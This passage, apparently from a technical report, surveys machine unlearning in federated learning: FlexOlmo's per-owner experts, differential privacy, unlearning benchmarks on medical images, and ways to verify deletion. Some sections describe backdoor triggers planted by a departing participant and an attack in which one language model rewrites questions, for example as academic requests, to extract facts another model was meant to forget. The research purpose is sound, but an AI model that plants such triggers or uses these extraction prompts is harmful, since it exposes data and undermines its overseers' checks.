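*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities that gives each data owner a separate module. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel modules (the experts) and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. The developers first train a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. Each data owner then copies that model's expert modules and trains the copy on private text, while the public expert and all other shared layers stay unchanged. The owner also trains one row of the router, which determines when the model uses the new expert. Finally, the developers combine the experts and router rows without further training.

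Deleting an owner's expert and that expert's router row removes the owner's data. Subtraction works because no expert trained on a model that another owner's data had changed. It failed in the toy example because A's and B's contributions depended on C's.

FlexOlmo, trained on public text and seven collections standing in for private data, averaged 52.4 points on a wide range of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

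A departed owner's data can leave a trace in the shared parts if the developers take an optional last step, which is to tune the whole router on public texts that resemble the private ones. Each owner selects these texts with a classifier trained on its own data, so the selection reflects that data. The tuning changes every owner's router row, and deleting one row afterwards leaves those changes in the others. The trace is probably tiny, but removal is no longer exact unless the developers repeat the tuning without the departed owner. Skipping this step would have lowered the score by about one point (from 52.4 to 51.3), which seems acceptable in return for a guarantee of exact removal.

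The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose data are in the public text or in another owner's collection. If one patient asks for deletion, only her hospital has to retrain its expert. Until then, the expert may reveal training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried to extract the rest. They succeeded for 1.6% of the documents with the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% with FlexOlmo including that expert, and 0.1% with a model not trained on the collection. For sensitive data, they recommend training the experts with differential privacy.

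### Limiting everyone's influence from the start

Even before anyone requests deletion, differential privacy limits what the model can learn from each participant. Participants scale down any update that exceeds a fixed length. The coordinator sums the updates and adds enough noise to hide the largest contribution one participant could make. The resulting model is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close to a model trained without that participant. Certified removal requires the same condition, so the deletion procedure can return the model unchanged, as Lamri and Maniatakos point out.

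The federation has to decide whether to use differential privacy before training starts because, as Romandini and colleagues' survey *Federated Unlearning* notes, it cannot simply be added to training that is already under way. The survey treats differential privacy as a complement to unlearning, partly because it does not remove harmful contributions from malicious participants.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy less when there are more participants. Suppose the noise added to each parameter of the summed updates has a standard deviation equal to the maximum update length. For the prostate network and ten hospitals, the noise in the average update would be about 276 times as long as the longest permitted update. With 10,000 phones, it would be 0.28 times as long. Hospitals would do better to hide each patient's contribution rather than the whole hospital's, which also fits the right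 to erasure more closely. *SIFU* leaves differential privacy out of its main charts because it did so badly in tests with 100 participants. The paper attributes this to differential privacy protecting every participant, while unlearning only has to remove a few.

#### Why the bound weakens for groups

The bound weakens for ten people just as it does for one patient with several scans. With $\delta=0$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for one person becomes 10 for ten people, so the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of up to about 22,000 instead of 2.7. If $\delta$ is not zero, the standard bound for ten people also multiplies it by about 81,000, which turns a $\delta$ of 0.00001 into 0.8 and leaves practically no guarantee.

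If ten strangers ask for deletion, each still has the original protection, because an attacker looking for one of them has to tell whether that one person was in the training data. But the bound no longer ensures that the model resembles one trained without all ten. This matters when the people who ask for deletion have something in common, such as a hereditary condition in one family, which the model could learn from the group but hardly from any single member. To keep the same guarantee for more deletions, the federation would have to add more noise from the start. Lamri and Maniatakos therefore consider differential privacy a valid but poor way to certify deletion.

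#### Google's keyboard

The best-known deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, whose next-word prediction Ng and colleagues cite as a success of federated learning. Google described the privacy system in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). Each phone limits the length of its update and must wait a minimum time before taking part again, and the training algorithm adds noise calculated for this pattern of participation. Google reported training more than twenty models this way and said that all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction now had differential privacy guarantees.

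Google states the guarantee as $\rho$, which ranged from 0.2 to 2 across these models. With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, this corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 4.5 to 15.6, or factors of 90 to nearly six million. These factors exaggerate the risk for some attacks. With Gaussian noise of this strength, a membership test with 1% false alarms could detect at most about 5% of participating phones when $\rho$ is 0.2, and 37% when it is 2. The guarantee covers everything that one phone contributed, so somebody who also types on a tablet counts as a group of two.

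### Which guarantees cover deep networks

Neither differential privacy nor the exact methods depend on the shape of the loss. Differential privacy limits the updates and adds noise, which works for any model. Convexity matters mainly when a proof requires predicting how a model would have developed without the deleted data.

| Method | Guarantee | Needs a convex loss? |
|---|---|---|
| SIFU | Certified removal of participants | Not formally, but the bound is of little use without one |
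| Wu, Tao and colleagues' correction | Certified removal of records | Yes |
| Separate groups | Exact removal | No |
| Yin and colleagues' sampling | Exact removal of records | No |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | Exact removal of an owner's module | No |
| Differential privacy | Limited influence, without removal | No |

Researchers are trying to close this gap for centralised training. The survey *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) describes certified methods for non-convex losses, most of which continue training with added noise. For a deep network in a federation, the practical options are currently differential privacy or a system built for removal.

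### Whether limited influence counts as erasure

A controller that relies on differential privacy would argue that the model contains no personal data to erase. The EDPB considers a model anonymous if the likelihood of extracting any person's data is insignificant, and differential privacy limits this likelihood for each person separately. Unlike a test against known attacks, the limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Even a large $\varepsilon$ can be meaningful. If a keyboard model would produce somebody's secret by chance once in a trillion attempts, a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of six million raises this to only six in a million. Requiring retraining would be odd if the retrained model were almost as likely to reveal the same data.

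The argument against this is that Article 17 requires the controller to erase data on request, but here the controller does nothing and keeps using a model that learned from the data. A mathematical limit on a person's influence also doesn't guarantee that the likelihood of identifying them is insignificant. The EDPB does not specify an acceptable $\varepsilon$. If a test could detect 37% of participants at a false-alarm rate of 1%, that likelihood would be hard to call insignificant where participation itself is sensitive, as it is when it reveals that someone has had a brain tumour, but hardly is when it reveals that they use a popular keyboard.

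The controller's argument is stronger if it presents differential privacy as evidence of anonymity rather than as a form of erasure. It would still have to delete the patient's original scans and show that the guarantee covers all her records with an $\varepsilon$ low enough for health data. If it cannot show this, the model may still contain her personal data, and adding noise during training does not fulfil her request.

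## How well removal works when it is tested

The evidence for removal methods without a proof comes from experiments that compare their results with the retrained reference. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, August 2026) makes this comparison for twelve methods on sixteen medical image datasets.

### Twelve methods on medical images

The tasks include classifying images of blood cells and colon tissue, outlining polyps, removing noise from CT scans and answering questions about X-rays. In most of the classification tests, 20 simulated participants trained a small network for 150 rounds. Each unlearning method then ran for five local passes through the data (epochs), and the remaining participants had five rounds to repair the model. The table shows the results for blood cells when one participant left.

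| Model | Accuracy on the leaver's images | Accuracy on retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5% | 64.2% |
| Retrained reference | 40.7% | 60.4% |
| FedRecovery | 42.2% | 61.5% |
| FedQUIT | 35.0% | 61.4% |
| FedEraser | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| Negated updates | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| FUSED | 48.9% | 66.3% |
| FedDNI | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| FedCARE | 25.5% | 56.3% |
| NoT | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| Halimi and colleagues | 10.8% | 17.7% |
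| Plain gradient ascent | 0% | 7.3% |

FedRecovery subtracts a weighted sum of saved updates and adds noise. FedQUIT trains the model to imitate the original model's outputs with the correct answers suppressed. FedDNI injects noise, and FUSED trains small add-on modules on the retained data.

Chen and Shu ranked the methods by accuracy on retained images across four datasets. Only methods based on gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, were significantly worse than the leading group. Chen and Shu therefore advise against gradient ascent but don't name a best method.

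This ranking measures how much each method damages the model, not how well it makes the model forget. FUSED and FedDNI ranked well, but the models they produced recognised slightly more of the blood cells in the departing client's data than the original model did, so the two methods had apparently removed nothing.

The settings may also have been unfair to some methods. NoT relies on further training, and five rounds is far fewer than Mora and colleagues needed to repair their prostate model. For Halimi and colleagues' method, Chen and Shu let the parameters move up to 10 units from the reference model, although the original and retrained classifiers were only about 0.35 apart on average. A tighter limit might have done less damage.

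Each retrained model used the same random seed as the original, which makes the distance between their parameters more informative than in Wei and colleagues' experiment. FedRecovery reduced the average distance for classifiers from 0.35 to 0.31. Every other method with a reported figure increased it, to between 0.38 (negated updates) and 1.56 (FedDNI). FedRecovery was also the only method that brought the classifiers' outputs clearly closer to those of the retrained model. On the outlining task, most methods roughly halved the difference in outputs.

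Removal was usually much faster than retraining. On the four datasets timed, FedEraser ran at 0.6 to 1.1 times the speed of retraining, while the other methods were 15 to 107 times as fast. These figures exclude the time spent on repair. If five repair rounds took a thirtieth of the time of the original 150 rounds, even the fastest method would be about 23 times as fast as retraining.

### Easy requests and uneven data

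Chen and Shu argue that the difficulty of the request matters more than the choice of method. On colon tissue, the original model recognised only 5% of the departing participant's images and the retrained model 2%, so there was little to remove. They attribute this to other participants holding the same tissue types, but in that case the model should have recognised the images well. Random guessing among the nine types would give 11%, so it seems more likely that the model had never learned to recognise these images.

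In a harder test, the leaver was the only participant with images of a certain class. Chen and Shu report that this widened the differences between methods, but their figures only partly support this. FedCARE and BFU, a Bayesian method, did badly, though both had already failed on some ordinary requests. Among the six methods at the top of the table, retained accuracy on blood cells varied by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary test, and it also varied less on abdominal CT and colon tissue.

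Changing the network had a larger effect. With the small network, FedQUIT matched the retrained model's score of 76% on retained abdominal CT images. With a larger network, ResNet-18, FedQUIT scored 71%, compared with 85% for retraining and 87% for negated updates. A hospital federation therefore could not choose a method from the small network's results alone.

Chen and Shu also varied how unevenly the image classes were spread across participants. More uneven data lowered accuracy even for the retrained model, but the better methods stayed close together. FedCARE's accuracy fell much more. On colon tissue, its accuracy on retained images was 68% with moderately uneven data, about the same as retraining, but only 22% with very uneven data, where retraining gave 55%. FedCARE's developers had tested it with ten participants on digits and small photographs.

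Chen and Shu added participants to the federation while keeping the unevenness of the data fixed, so each participant had fewer images. Retained accuracy fell and FedCARE became unstable. The retrained model still did well on the leaver's images at every federation size, so enlarging the federation did not by itself make the leaver's data harder to replace.

### What membership inference still finds

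The most relevant test for the ten hospitals is outlining polyps, because it resembles outlining tumours. Accuracy on this task is almost useless for measuring forgetting. On one dataset, the original model scored 0.570 for overlap with the correct outlines of the leaver's images, and the retrained model scored 0.557, because it had learned nearly everything it needed from the other participants' images.

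Chen and Shu therefore used a membership-inference attack calibrated for each image. The attack compares the unlearned model's confidence on an image with the usual confidence of reference models trained with and without that image, and checks which group it resembles. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 0.8 means the attack ranks a removed image above an unused one 80% of the time.

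On the two polyp datasets, FedRecovery scored 0.77 and 0.80, and negated updates scored 0.71 and 0.68. FedEraser did better, with lower scores of 0.51 and 0.65. In the classification tests, a simpler attack that did not calibrate for individual images stayed near chance, so it would have missed the smaller traces that calibration revealed on blood cells. Chen and Shu give no score for the original outlining models, so it is unclear how much any method reduced the risk.

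FedRecovery's parameters thus came closest to those of the retrained classifiers, but it left some of the clearest traces of membership. Wei and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After FedRecovery, their model still recognised 44% of the photographs it had memorised most strongly, compared with 12% after retraining.

Small differences in these scores mean little. For questions about X-rays, a stricter attack, set to allow 1% false alarms, flagged 7% of the removed examples in the retrained model, even though that model had never seen them. The scores of 0.68 to 0.80 for polyps are harder to dismiss.

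### Whether deleted data stay deleted

Removal may only suppress what the model learned from a participant, so that it returns when the others continue training. Cai and Zhang (April 2026) tested this in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging*, using five simulated participants and brain scans for classifying dementia. The departing participant had planted a trigger that made the model give a chosen wrong answer. They measured how often the trigger worked just after removal and again after ten more rounds of training.

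| Method | Just after removal | Ten rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Halimi and colleagues | 35.5% | 90.7% |
| FedRecovery | 32.1% | 88.5% |
| FedEraser | 25.5% | 25.6% |
| FedOSD | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Cai and Zhang's method | 28.2% | 28.3% |

Only the leaver's data contained the trigger, so the remaining participants could not have reintroduced it. Cai and Zhang suggest that gradient ascent changes the model's outputs but leaves the underlying features in place, and further training reactivates them. A hospital that tested the model only on the day of removal would have missed the trigger's return.

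In Cai and Zhang's own method, the departing hospital unlearns while the others continue training. The coordinator then trains the model to give the same answer to an image with and without an added disturbance. Removal took 295 seconds, while retraining took 5,420. Without the coordinator's step, the trigger still worked 90% of the time.

However, the paper describes this step as aligning the model's answers to clean and triggered images, which teaches the model to ignore the mark used to test forgetting. An ordinary patient's scans don't contain that mark. The coordinator also needs images to train on, which it normally doesn't have. The retrained model is a doubtful reference too, because it scored 75% on ordinary scans while Cai and Zhang's model scored 84%, which suggests that retraining stopped too early.

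Chen and Shu found that triggers did not return after removal with FedEraser, negated updates, FedQUIT or FedCARE, but they did not check the two methods that failed in Cai and Zhang's test. FedEraser passed the tests in both studies. Whether a trigger returns therefore seems to depend on how it was removed. Wei and colleagues had found that ordinary further training soon erased a trigger.

Removing a whole class was less durable. After three epochs of training on the deleted class, the models recognised it again. Chen and Shu attribute this to features that survived removal. But the retrained model had never seen the class and also learned it within three epochs, so rapid relearning doesn't prove that deleted data were still in the model.

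Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise the same objection to tests of language models, some of which teach the model new information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had avoided this problem by training a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then testing it on others. The model regained 88% of its earlier accuracy, which is better evidence that the information had remained.

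There is little evidence on repeated deletion requests. Chen and Shu tested negated updates and FedQUIT on blood cell images by removing three participants one after another, and found that the damage did not build up. They measured accuracy on the retained images, which shows that the model remained useful, but not that it had forgotten all three participants equally well.

### Choosing who takes part in recovery

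If only some participants are available to repair the model, it may matter which ones. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, studied this in October 2026 with 64 simulated participants, one of which had given its images wrong labels. During training, the coordinator keeps a summary of the direction of each participant's updates to the model's last layer, with extra weight for rounds in which learning appears to speed up. When somebody leaves, it gives every remaining participant a score:

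$$\text{score}_i=\beta\,s_i+(1-\beta)(1-c_i)$$

Here $s_i$ measures how well participant $i$'s updates agreed with the changes in the shared model, $c_i$ measures how similar those updates were to the leaver's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The 25 participants with the highest scores then train for 20 rounds.

When small photographs were spread very unevenly, the resulting model reached 54.5% on retained data with $\beta=0.5$, close to the 55.3% from retraining. Choosing the 25 lowest scores instead gave 41.1%. When the data was spread more evenly, the same choice changed the result by only about one percentage point (82.8% against 81.9%).

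Nguyen and Pham report about 69% less communication and 57–61% less computation than retraining, counting the original training. On the small photographs, communication fell from 845 GB to 259 GB. The 259 GB figure fits 150 training rounds with 16 participants each, plus the 20 recovery rounds, which would account for about 45 GB. The 845 GB figure fits 150 rounds with all 63 remaining participants. If retraining also used 16 participants per round, it would need only about 215 GB, and recovery alone would still use about 79% less communication than that.

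Some other methods transmitted less but damaged the model more. FedRecovery needed 215 GB in total and reached 37.1% on retained data, while FUSED needed 217 GB and reached 49.9%.

The leaver's wrong labels made forgetting easier, as in FedUP's main test. The coordinator has to see and summarise individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Choosing participants unlike the leaver could also reduce accuracy for patients who resemble the leaver's. A group of ten hospitals would gain little from choosing participants, because only nine remain after one leaves and the group probably needs all of them.

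### Facts recovered from a language model

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study by Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Microsoft Research published a summary, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026. In this non-federated experiment, the researchers trained one language model with 3 billion parameters on invented biographies of 200 authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them.

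Three of the four methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely the model's answers resemble those of a retrained model. A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, for example by claiming that the answer was for academic research, and revised the prompt after each failed attempt. The researchers counted these attacks as successful in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the removal method, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

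These percentages probably overstate how much the model remembered. A third language model judged the answers, and a person who checked ten of them agreed with seven verdicts. In one case, the judge counted an answer as a leak although the model being tested had invented both parents' occupations. Other answers were easy to guess, such as that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues didn't run the attacks on a retrained model, so nobody can tell how many successes were guesses. Some can't have been guesses, because the model also reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his writing.

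The warning applies to federated language models as well, because an attacker can query a trained model in the same way whether its training data came from one place or many. If a federation removes data by adjusting the finished model, a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that the data are gone. The study's percentages don't carry over, because it tested other removal methods on a few invented facts. They also don't apply to a model that outlines tumours, which cannot be prompted to reveal a patient's name, or to exact removal of the kind FlexOlmo offers.

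### What the experiments leave out

Chen and Shu ran all their tests as simulations on two graphics cards. A few of their datasets are divided by the hospital that supplied the data, such as tissue slides from five hospitals and brain scans from three, but the simulations don't include hospitals going offline, replacing their scanners or refusing to help. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) criticises most research for dividing data artificially and paying too little attention to how federations would carry out removal in practice.

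The models are also small. Those in *Lethe* have between about 0.2 million and 12 million trainable parameters, while FlexOlmo starts from a model with 7 billion. The results for FedQUIT changed when Chen and Shu moved to a larger network, so it would be risky to assume that any of these results hold for a model hundreds of times larger still.

The tests also mostly leave out individual patients. *Lethe* removes a random tenth of the images to represent patients who withdraw. But one patient's scans resemble each other, so an average over a random tenth is weak evidence of how well removal would work for our patient's six scans.

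The tests also involve unrealistically few requests. In *Split Federated Unlearning*, Chen and colleagues studied departures with ten participants and mainly a single request, but the operator of a keyboard used by millions could receive thousands. At five repair rounds per request, as in *Lethe*, handling 30 requests separately would take as many rounds as the original training. The operator would therefore have to process requests in batches, and these studies did not test whether small errors add up over hundreds of batches.

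## What tests on the finished model can prove

In the experiments above, the researchers could compare each result with a retrained model and knew that the removal method had run. A departing hospital has only its own scans, the old model, the new model and the coordinator's word that the removal was done. The coordinator may have made a mistake or skipped the removal to save money.

### Marking data before leaving

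The obvious check is whether the new model does worse on the hospital's data. *VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found this check unreliable in simulations with 100 participants. When one participant left and no removal method was applied, the final model recognised 85% of that participant's photographs, compared with 87% if the participant had stayed. Five of the seven removal methods tested also changed the model's performance on the departing participant's data too little for the participant to be sure anything had happened.

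VeriFi therefore has the participant mark some of its data first:

1. The participant announces that it is leaving, trains its local model on a set of marked examples and uploads the result.
2. The coordinator averages this into the shared model and then runs the removal method.
3. Over the following rounds, the participant measures how the shared model responds to the marked examples.
4. It accepts the removal if the response has changed enough since the marking.

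With $\psi$ for the measured response, the condition is

$$|\psi(w_{\text{marked}})-\psi(w_{\text{new}})|\ge\delta$$

The mark can be a planted trigger, but Gao and colleagues prefer examples that the participant already holds and the model gets wrong. If the model mistakes some of the participant's handwritten 7s for 2s, the participant labels them as 2s and trains until the loss on them is low. Removal should then raise the loss again. On small photographs, retraining raised it from 12.3 to 28.1. These marks also survived when the coordinator filtered out unusual updates to guard against sabotage, whereas the trigger then worked only 6–10% of the time even before removal. However, marking lowered the final model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and a hospital that marked a shared tumour model would be deliberately teaching it a mistake.

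Setting the threshold $\delta$ is difficult because marks can fade by themselves. On small photographs, the trigger worked about 85% of the time after marking but only 30% of the time by the end of training, although nobody had removed anything. Retraining reduced the rate to zero. If $\delta$ had been 50 percentage points, the participant would have believed a coordinator that claimed to have deleted the data but had done nothing.

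Marks planted on departure are also weak evidence about what the model learned earlier. Gao and colleagues recommend using them with their own removal method, which shrinks the leaver's latest update to a tenth and replaces all other updates in that round with a step back towards an earlier shared model. With their settings for small photographs, the result is about nine-tenths the model from round 40 and one-tenth the current one. The participant planted its marks in round 110, so the older model never contained them, and the final model's response to them changes as the test requires. But the final model still contains whatever the leaver contributed in the first 40 rounds. Gao and colleagues argue that marks are representative because the model's performance on them and on the leaver's other data changed together, but they measured this with full retraining, which removes both.

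VeriFi assumes a trusted coordinator, so it mainly measures how well an honest removal worked. In one test of dishonest behaviour, another participant saved the shared model before the removal and uploaded it again afterwards. The departing participant noticed if the saved copy contained the marks, but not if it was saved outside the marking period.

In *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026), each participant adds a faint pattern, or fingerprint, to its updates during the original training. After removal, the participant or its peers query the model with marked data and accept if the fingerprint's remaining influence is below a threshold. This could cover much more of the training than VeriFi's late marks. However, the check does not require a high score before removal, so a fingerprint that had already disappeared in the averaging would count as a successful removal. The paper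 reports only runs in which removal took place, all of which passed. It therefore does not show how often the check would detect that the coordinator had skipped the removal.

### A threshold on gradient differences

An outside auditor cannot use the hospital's scans, so some proposals have the participant send a calculation instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiably Forgotten?*, describe a proof of unlearning based on gradients. For each forget example $x$, the participant computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ on the old model and on the new one, and sends the auditor the difference. The auditor accepts if, for every example,

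$$\lVert\nabla\ell(w_{\text{old}};x)-\nabla\ell(w_{\text{new}};x)\rVert\le\tau$$

If the coordinator returns the old model unchanged, the two gradients are identical, so their difference is zero and passes the test however strict the threshold $\tau$ is.

Honest removal, by contrast, can fail the test. In the toy model, C's gradient is the parameter minus 9. The parameter is 2.25 after two rounds and 0 after retraining, so the gradients are −6.75 and −9, a difference of 2.25. An auditor with a threshold of 1 would accept the unchanged model and reject the retrained one.

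Reversing the inequality would make the unchanged model fail, but any sufficiently damaged model would then pass. A genuinely retrained model could also fail on examples that the retained data support, because their gradients would hardly change.

Zhang, Li and colleagues cite four works for such proofs. One of them, VeriFi, does the opposite by requiring a minimum change, and it measures the response to marked examples instead of comparing gradients. Another, *Updates-Leak*, is about attacks and does not propose a verification protocol. The flaw is therefore in the rule as *Verifiably Forgotten?* states it, and does not count against verification protocols in general.

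The paper's main finding is a different weakness, that the auditor can reconstruct deleted images from the differences. To defend against this, the participant instead sends a random vector intended to have the same length as the true difference. Only the vector's length is then meaningful, and the auditor cannot recompute it without the data.

### The forging argument

A better measurement would not solve the problem if the same model could have come from different data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that it could. They imagine an operator that has kept a complete training log, with every intermediate model and the batch of examples that produced the next one. Their argument runs as follows:

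1. A training step depends on the data only through the average gradient of a batch.
2. Different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same.
3. Anyone who repeats a step to check it must tolerate a small error, because computers differ in how they round.
4. The operator can therefore replace every batch that contains the deleted record with one that does not but gives nearly the same step. The intermediate models stay as they were, and the edited log passes the check.
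5. The same parameters, and even the same sequence of models, are thus compatible both with having used the record and with never having used it.

This substitution is called forging. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes exact forgery, where the gradients match perfectly, from approximate forgery, where a small error remains. The operator can replace only the deleted record or, as *The Measure of Deception* (2025) points out, the entire batch.

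Forging can be trivial when the model has one parameter. A batch with the target values 0 and 9 has the same average gradient as one with 4 and 5, because only the average of 4.5 matters. But forging would fail in the toy federation, where only zeros remain after C leaves and no batch of zeros can match the gradient of a 9. Whether an operator can forge a step therefore depends on what other data it has. A scan of a common tumour should be easier to replace than one of a rare condition.

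Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches help. If single gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ and a batch contains $b$ examples, then

$$\Pr[\text{batch average is at least } \epsilon \text{ from the mean}]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

Two large batches are both likely to be close to the mean, and therefore to each other. The general theorem shows only that forgeable datasets exist for any tolerance, provided the operator can choose the batch size and collect as much more data as it likes. It does not imply that an operator could forge the training log of ten particular hospitals.

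In an experiment with handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues drew random batches without the deleted digit and kept the one whose training step came closest to the original. With 1,000 digits per batch, the error was about one millionth. But at their learning rate of 0.01, a single digit contributes only a hundred-thousandth of its own gradient to a step, so the error could be as large as the influence that the operator wants to hide.

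#### The reply and what survives it

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reply that many training steps cannot be forged. They give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced the same parameters at a given step. These conditions are quick to check, and all the checkpoints sampled in their experiments met them. Baluta has suggested that courts could use the test in disputes over whether a company trained on copyrighted work.

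This objection to the second premise is serious when the match must be exact. It is weaker for near matches, which a checker must also exclude if it tolerates rounding errors. The test also requires the intermediate models and the batches, so a hospital that has only the finished model cannot use it. If two hospitals hold the same scan, nobody can tell from the parameters whose copy the model learned from.

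Finished parameters still do not, in general, prove which data an operator used. Thudi and colleagues go further and consider it a mistake to define unlearning by closeness to a retrained model, because then "one could unlearn without modifying the model at all". That does not follow under the definitions of exact and certified removal, which compare how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce a given model. Suppose a language model recites a patient's letter word for word. Some carefully chosen sequence of other texts might produce the same parameters, but ordinary retraining with randomly drawn batches would practically never do so. Returning that model unchanged would therefore violate both definitions.

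Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that the operator could choose the batches so that the probabilities match as well. But choosing batches this way changes the retraining procedure, and the definitions compare the model with the result of ordinary retraining. The forging argument limits what anyone can prove from a model, but does not make forgetting meaningless. It also supports their advice to audit the procedure, for example with cryptographic evidence of how it ran.

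### Membership inference without a baseline

A hospital might instead try to prove that its data are still in the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that using membership inference for this is statistically unsound. A positive result is convincing only if the attack rarely gives one for models trained without the hospital's data. To measure that false-alarm rate, an outsider would have to train such models, but would not know what else was in the training data and usually could not afford the training.

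The argument concerns large models trained on web data. Ten hospitals could feasibly retrain, but they would then have the retrained reference model and could use it. In VeriFi's tests, the attack flagged about as many of the leaver's examples after full retraining as before, and sometimes more, so the missing baseline matters in federations too. Gao and colleagues attribute this result to similar data held by other participants.

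Zhang, Das and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound: membership inference on planted examples (canaries), watermarks in the training data, and extraction of the data from the model.

A canary test doesn't require the hospital to train another model as a baseline. Suppose that the hospital creates 1,000 random patterns, picks one at random and adds only that one to its training data. A model that wasn't trained on the pattern has no reason to respond to it more strongly than to the other 999, so the pattern has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If it still ranks first after removal, the hospital has good evidence that the pattern's influence remains. The hospital knows the false-alarm rate because it made the random choice itself.

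### What a pass and a failure are worth

The checks differ greatly in how they treat a model that nobody changed and one that somebody properly retrained.

| Check | Accepted if | Unchanged model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFi | The response to the marks changes by at least δ | Fails, unless the marks fade in further training | Passes if the marks had taken hold |
| PrivEraserVerify | The fingerprint score is below δ | Fails only if the fingerprint had taken hold | Should pass |
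| Gradient differences | The difference is at most τ | Always passes | May fail |
| Membership inference | The attack no longer identifies the data | Passes if the attack never worked | May fail if others hold similar data |

A failed test is strong evidence if its false-alarm rate is known and low. If the model still responds to a canary that only the departing hospital had, or reproduces one of its records, the data still influence the model, which contradicts any claim that the coordinator retrained without them. It doesn't prove dishonesty, because the removal method may have been weak or another hospital may have held a copy of the record.

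A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. It shows only that one copy of the model no longer responds to certain inputs in a certain way, and the coordinator could be using another copy elsewhere. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether the data's influence is gone and whether the coordinator carried out the agreed procedure. It concludes that testing alone cannot establish the second, because a dishonest party could produce the expected results without running the procedure.

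*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorted existing checks into two types and showed that operators can get past both while keeping the information they were asked to delete. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) reported that a model could pass tests of its outputs about 97% of the time with its original internal state intact. FedUP's filter has a similar effect without any dishonest intent, since it changes the model's outputs but not its parameters.

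Zhou and colleagues instead propose comparing the internal activations of the old and new models. In their experiments, this rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. The ten hospitals could run this check because they hold both models in full. But it has been shown to work against only one known deception, and an operator that knew about the check might find another that gets past it.

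A badly chosen threshold can also make a pass misleading. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a drop of more than 90% in performance on the deleted data as one possible sign of complete removal. The retrained models of Wei and colleagues still recognised about 80% of the leaver's photographs, so they would have failed this test.

### Six scans against two thousand

The patient who wants six scans removed can't test the model as reliably as her hospital can, partly because she has so few examples. Suppose a membership attack gives a positive result for 60% of the scans that still influence the model and 50% of those that don't. For 2,000 scans, the attack would give about 1,200 positives if they still had influence and 1,000 if they didn't. Chance would typically shift the count by only about 22 if the results were independent, so the hospital could easily tell the two cases apart. For six scans,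 the expected counts are 3.6 and 3. Even if the results were independent, six positives out of six would be weak evidence, since it would happen 4.7% of the time if the scans still had influence and 1.6% of the time if they didn't. She would also need to know the 50% baseline.

Marking would not help her much either. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises existing checks for nearly always altering examples before training and for covering only a small subset chosen in advance. She had no reason to mark her scans before she knew she would want them removed. In VeriFi's tests, participants put the trigger into 10–30% of their data, which for her hospital would be at least 200 scans. The marks also became harder to detect when the coordinator averaged more participants per round. A canary in one patient's scans would have a good false-alarm rate, but it might leave no measurable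 trace in the model, and then its absence after removal would prove nothing.

Her chances are better if she has a rare condition. In the invented example above, retrained models outlined such a patient's tumour correctly only 10% of the time, so a new model that still outlined it correctly would be reasonable evidence that her influence remained. But she doesn't have the retrained models needed to calculate that 10%, and she probably doesn't have the shared model either. She would have to ask her hospital to run the test, even though the hospital is the controller whose answer she wants to check.

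## Proving that the deletion procedure was carried out

Nobody can tell from the finished model how it was produced, so some researchers want the coordinator to prove that it followed an agreed removal procedure. Cryptography allows the coordinator to do this without disclosing anyone's scans or updates. However, a coordinator can prove that it followed a procedure exactly even if the procedure removes very little.

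### Four building blocks

A participant can commit to its data without revealing them. It combines the data with a random number, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the two (a hash) and publishes it. Nobody can work out the data from the hash. When the participant later reveals the data and the random number, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. A match proves that the participant hasn't changed its data since publishing the hash. It doesn't prove that the data were genuine to begin with, so the others still have to trust the participant on that.

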